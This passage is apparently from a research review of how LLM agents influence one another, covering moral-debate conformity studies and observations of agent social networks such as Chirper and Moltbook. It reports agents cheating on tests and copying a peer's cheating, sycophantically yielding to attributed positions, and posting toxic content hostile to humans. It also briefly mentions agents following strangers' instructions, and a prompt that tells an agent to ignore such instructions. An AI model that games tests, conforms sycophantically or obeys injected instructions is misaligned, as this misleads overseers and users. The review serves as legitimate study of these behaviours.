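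The order in which the models spoke could change who was blamed. GPT-4.1 usually sided with the post's author. In groups of three, over 70% of verdicts cleared the author when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude spoke last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A designer who chose the order for convenience would have unintentionally influenced the moral judgments.

The researchers ran each debate only once, and all three models are now old. The exact rates probably don't apply to current models, but the study gives a good reason to test more than one speaking order.

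### Whether the reasons changed too

If an argument changes a model's verdict, the model's stated reasons should change too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen checked for this by having another language model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1's explanations were labeled more often with personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, Claude's with constructive dialogue and reconciliation, and Gemini's with empathy.

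The overlap between two models' values rose by 30–60% when they disagreed at first but later reached a consensus, and by only 6–17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty after changing their verdicts, and GPT-4.1 most often adopted appeals to empathy.

This pattern could come from persuasion, or from a model giving way first and then adopting the other's justification. In a further test, when the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy, the models invoked it 20–40% more often, but the debates went much as before. The values a model cites in its explanation may therefore have little influence on whether it gives way.

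Frequent changes of verdict do not indicate successful persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in up to 45% of cases, more than any other model tested, but its debates ended without agreement about twice as often as those of the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

### Separating persuasion from pressure

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that a model's answer can change simply because someone asks it again. Researchers can control for this by having a model reconsider alone for as many rounds as the group talks. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses such a control to separate conformity from other changes of mind. Keshmirian and colleagues also had a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. This reportedly produced no significant utilitarian shift, which would mean extra thinking alone doesn't explain the shift in the groups.

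Another control keeps the content the same and changes who supposedly wrote it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) first asked models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then mentioned a position that the model had not chosen and attributed it to different sources. GPT-4o came to prefer that position 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to the model's own previous answer, 44% for the user, and 17% for another AI. Better reasons can't explain the differences, because the position was the same. The differences may help explain why GPT-4.1 so rarely changed its verdict in the Reddit debates, where the conversation presented its earlier verdict as its own. Newer models were much less easily misled, and GPT-5.4 adopted only 12% of the positions that the prompt described as its own.

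Wang and Koch also tested how a model's judgment changed with the number of peers who disagreed. A model gave its judgment, read arguments from three copies of itself to which the researchers had assigned positions, and then judged again. The two weakest models lost confidence in roughly equal steps with each additional opponent. The five stronger models held firm against two opponents if they had one ally, and three of them were more confident with one ally than with three. When all three copies opposed them, the stronger models gave up their original position in 41.5% of trials on average, compared with 91.5% for the weaker ones.

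This looks like the behaviour of people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, who were much less likely to follow a wrong majority if one other person dissented. But replacing the last ally with an opponent also removes the only supporting argument from the prompt, so a model that responded only to arguments might give way at the same point. To separate the effect of numbers from the effect of arguments, researchers could show the same arguments every time and change only how many agents endorse each one. They could also show verdicts without arguments, as Hsing and colleagues did when they let their trained persuaders announce their votes but not explain them.

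In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents answered factual questions that depended on an unstated intermediate fact, then met a unanimous majority with a different answer. Agents that gave in still represented their original intermediate fact internally, even after the researchers removed their earlier answers from the prompt. In two Qwen models, artificially strengthening that representation brought the original answer back. These agents had apparently changed their answers without fully abandoning their original reasoning. The same test may be harder to run on a moral dilemma, because a moral verdict often doesn't depend on a single intermediate fact.

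### Whether discussion improves moral judgment

Researchers who want to measure improvement need cases with widely accepted answers, because disagreement on a real dilemma doesn't show that anyone is wrong. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes results on ETHICS, a collection of such cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was right 82.8% of the time alone and 83.1–83.4% in debates among three copies, depending on how the group reached its decision. GLM-4.7-Flash did slightly worse in a debate than alone. When one of the three GPT-OSS agents received a false fact, groups that decided by vote were 17.5 percentage points less accurate on the questions tested.

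*Silent Dissent* notes that debates tend to settle on the majority view even when that view is a shared mistake, a problem that accuracy alone can hide. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) counts unanimous errors separately from accuracy, and compares debate with independent voting that uses the same amount of computing. If discussion made unanimous errors more common, users who treat unanimity as a sign of reliability could be worse off, even if the average answer were slightly better.

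Discussion can also make agents drop details that a good judgment depends on. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, divided the facts of 710 disputed Reddit cases among agents and gave each agent an opening verdict to defend. After three rounds of open discussion, the answers of GPT-4.1 groups mentioned only 46.5% of the facts that the researchers' software had marked as critical. Gemini 3 groups retained 77% and Qwen 3.5 groups retained 78%. In a parallel test on news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they talked but only 19.2% when they answered three times without talking, so most of the loss came from the discussion. However, an agent may take a fact into account without mentioning it, and some shortening is normal when reaching a conclusion.

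Wan and colleagues tested whether the final judgment got worse, using less disputed cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Groups got 19.2% of them wrong. This probably overstates the harm, because groups could not improve on cases the model had already got right, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

Mixing different models seemed to help groups retain facts, but most of the apparent benefit could come from including better models rather than from their differences. On the news stories, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for groups of three GPT versions. Gemini and Qwen also kept more facts than GPT-4.1 when each model talked only with copies of itself, and the average for the three models in those separate groups was about 56%.

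Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Without that instruction, groups tended to return to the answer their model would give if asked directly. In the ethical cases, the final majority matched that answer 66–76% of the time, although the agents had started with different facts and assigned verdicts. Much of the consensus therefore seems to come from what the agents, as copies of the same model, had in common before the discussion.

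## Observations of agents on social networks

Some companies run social networks on which every account supposedly belongs to an AI agent. These networks might show whether agents pick up norms through ordinary contact, because nobody assigns the agents a game or hides a norm for them to find. But researchers can mostly just observe the agents, and must work out afterwards why they behaved as they did.

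### A year on Chirper

Chirper.ai resembles the social network X. A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its character, called a backstory, and the platform then runs the agent. The agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as posting, replying or following another agent. It can use a record of its past posts and actions, which the platform keeps. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

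Hashemi and Macy first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Agents were about 1.9 times as likely to follow an agent with similar posts as a random one. They then looked for influence by measuring how the similarity between connected agents' posts changed as the connection aged. The similarity rose about sixfold in a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so matching backstories can't explain all of the increase.

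Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but call their study descriptive, not causal. That caution is justified, because the platform switched its underlying models around July 2023, and a new model could have changed every agent's style at once. The agents' posts also became easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written over time, which suggests a platform-wide change. If all the agents were drifting towards one style, both neighbours and unconnected agents would grow more alike. Comparing neighbours with pairs that never connected would show how much the connection mattered.

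The change of models comes from Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, who had a better way of dealing with it. They studied about 20,000 Chirper agents and 1.5 million posts from May 2023 to April 2024. A language model scored each agent's wording every week from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). The researchers then modelled the change from one week to the next:

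$$X_t - X_{t-1} = \varphi X_{t-1} + \gamma N_{t-1} + \alpha + \tau_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the agent's score in week $t$, and $N_{t-1}$ is the previous week's average score among the agents it follows. The term $\varphi X_{t-1}$ allows for a return to the agent's usual level, which $\alpha$ represents. The term $\tau_t$ accounts for anything that shifted all the agents equally that week, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the remainder. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures influence and is positive if agents move towards those they follow.

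The estimate of $\gamma$ was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48. Agents already tended to follow others with similar scores in the first eight weeks, before any measurable influence. The influence was modest and concerned writing style. A shared style isn't a norm unless others disapprove of departures from it, and the study did not measure disapproval.

### Toxic posts and a reminder

Hashemi and Macy also used Google software to rate the toxicity of each post, and found that 31% of agents had published at least one toxic post. Hostility to humans was a major theme. Toxic agents clustered together only slightly, scoring 0.064 on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (complete separation), compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. If agents had mainly learned toxicity from those they followed, one would expect more clustering.

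The researchers then asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Half of the agents first had to consider what harm the post might do, and they were 43% less willing to share it. The comparison was controlled, but it measured only what the agents said they would do. Hashemi and Macy didn't check whether the reminder changed any later posts, so the effect may last only while the reminder is in the prompt.

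### Whether Moltbook changes its members

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, resembles Reddit. Agents post in forums on particular topics, and they comment and vote on one another's posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part in the network changes what an agent writes, using 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents from the launch to 8 February. For each group of ten consecutive posts by an agent, they checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the three with the most votes and away from the three with the fewest. The real votes predicted the agents' later posts no better than randomly shuffled votes did.

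Commenting had no visible effect either. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no more similar to that post in content than its previous 20. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

These tests measure the content of whole posts, so the researchers could have missed an agent learning a narrow norm, such as never publishing passwords. The tests also cover less than two weeks. Still, the comparison with shuffled votes is a good test, and it showed no sign that approval shaped the agents' writing.

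Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach the opposite conclusion, that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities. They used a larger collection of 148,335 agents and 1.04 million posts, from 27 January to 28 February. They compared each agent's posts with its public description of itself, before and after its most popular post. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less similar to their descriptions afterwards, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

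That conclusion needs a comparison with agents that received no such reward, because agents drifted from their descriptions over their first week anyway. A token-trading scheme called mbc-20 also flooded Moltbook with automated messages that month. On 9 February, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data end, such messages made up 96% of all posts. An agent that joined the trading would have moved away from its description even if nobody had voted for anything it wrote.

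### How sorting can look like imitation

Suppose a forum has ten agents, and five of them add a safety warning to every post because their owners told them to. Over a month, four of the five that never give warnings stop posting and are replaced by four whose owners also asked for warnings. The share of agents giving warnings rises from 50% to 90%, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Someone who compared only the first and last weeks would probably conclude that the forum had developed a norm.

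Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found evidence of this process on Moltbook. Their archive covers 179,062 agents and 3.1 million posts from 27 January to 6 May, and they examined 42 forums closely. The forums' vocabularies grew more distinct from one another. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 forums and significantly less alike within eight others.

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums mostly attract and keep agents that already fit. Newcomers' first posts were more similar to their chosen forum (0.47) than to a random other forum (0.34), and agents whose posts were more typical of their forum stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4. Among agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, the researchers found no significant convergence in any of the forums that had converged overall. These long-staying agents should have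 converged the most if agents were adapting to their forums.

Their data have another possible explanation. An agent on Moltbook can read the current thread before it writes, so its first post may match the forum because of in-context learning. The result would look the same as if the agent's writing had already matched the forum when it arrived. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by assigning agents to random forums just before they post and measuring how quickly their writing changes.

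Researchers also disagree about whether the forums are becoming more distinct. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which follows Moltbook until 31 July, reports that the link between a forum's identity and its content weakened over time. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures, which may explain the conflict.

Li, Han and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents don't appear to have an explicit memory of their own past, while Li, Li and Zhou list the platform as one whose agents do. Without such a memory, an agent could respond to a correction in one thread and show no trace of it in the next. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared the first eight weeks of Moltbook with those of a new human community, and found significant continuity over time in how words were used only in the human one. It suggests that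 agents with longer memories might behave differently.

### The people behind the agents

Moltbook became famous in its first days for agents that founded a religion, "Crustafarianism", and published manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of this. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, and an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

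Ning Li, who wrote that paper, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. The software that runs most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so irregular posting might mean a person had stepped in. Li's measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts, divided by the average gap. Li examined 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. None of the six most famous phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

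The percentages are rough. An agent that wakes every four hours and, with no human involved, posts at random on one in four wakings would score about 0.87, too high to count as autonomous. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it woke. An account would also count as autonomous if a person wrote every post and scheduled them at perfectly regular intervals.

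Li tested the method mainly by using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were operating them directly. But Li also says that regular agents came back before human operators because they needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts this account.

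The phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, is a clearer example of human influence. The platform's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, so thousands of agents could have picked up the phrase from that file without reading one another's posts.

### Warnings about risky posts

Agents on Moltbook often give each other instructions, and following a stranger's instructions can be dangerous for an agent with access to its owner's computer. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied whether other agents object, using an early snapshot of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as potentially risky if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe" or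 "risky".

Posts with instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation, but the word lists make it hard to tell whether it is. "You should read this poem" would count as a risky post. Instructions for installing software are likely to contain "run", and a discussion of software is likely to contain "unsafe", whether or not anyone objects to the instructions. The study also does not show whether any agent followed the instructions, or whether a warning led the post's author to stop giving them.

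Even an agent's genuine warnings may come from its owner's instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a prompt for a cautious Moltbook agent that tells it not to follow instructions in other agents' posts. An agent with such a prompt might warn others on its first day, before it could have learned anything from the community.

The flood of token-trading messages provides better evidence of disapproval. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about it in forums unrelated to trading, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations" left. These agents were reacting to a real nuisance, and some complained in forums the messages had not reached. But there were nearly 600,000 trading messages, and the study doesn't show that complaints persuaded any agent to stop. A language model might also complain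 about a feed full of computer code simply because people complain about spam.

### Comparison with the experiments

There is only weak evidence from social networks that agents adopt and keep norms. The clearest sign of influence is a change in writing style on Chirper that was detectable for 16 weeks. None of these studies followed agents that others had corrected to see whether they behaved differently later, in another forum or without an audience.

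This agrees with the experiments in which influence mostly disappeared once an agent lost the text that carried it. It agrees less well with the experiments in which agents quickly settled on a shared letter or copied a teammate's cheating. Those agents saw the relevant behaviour in their prompts just before they acted, and matching it earned them points or let them pass a test. An agent on Moltbook may never see the votes on its old posts, and gains nothing obvious by fitting in.

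Experiments also show that an observer could easily mistake differences between models for peer influence. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which assigned peers at random, a message from a cheating peer raised cheating among DeepSeek agents from 78.3% to 98.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini agents nearly always cheated whatever the peer did, and agents based on two Claude models never did. If a group of connected Gemini agents all cheated on a social network, they would seem to have learned it from each other, even though Gemini agents in the experiment cheated about as often without a cheating peer.

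A platform could learn much more by hiding warnings and votes from a random half of its agents for a month, then comparing what the two halves post once all the agents can see warnings and votes again.
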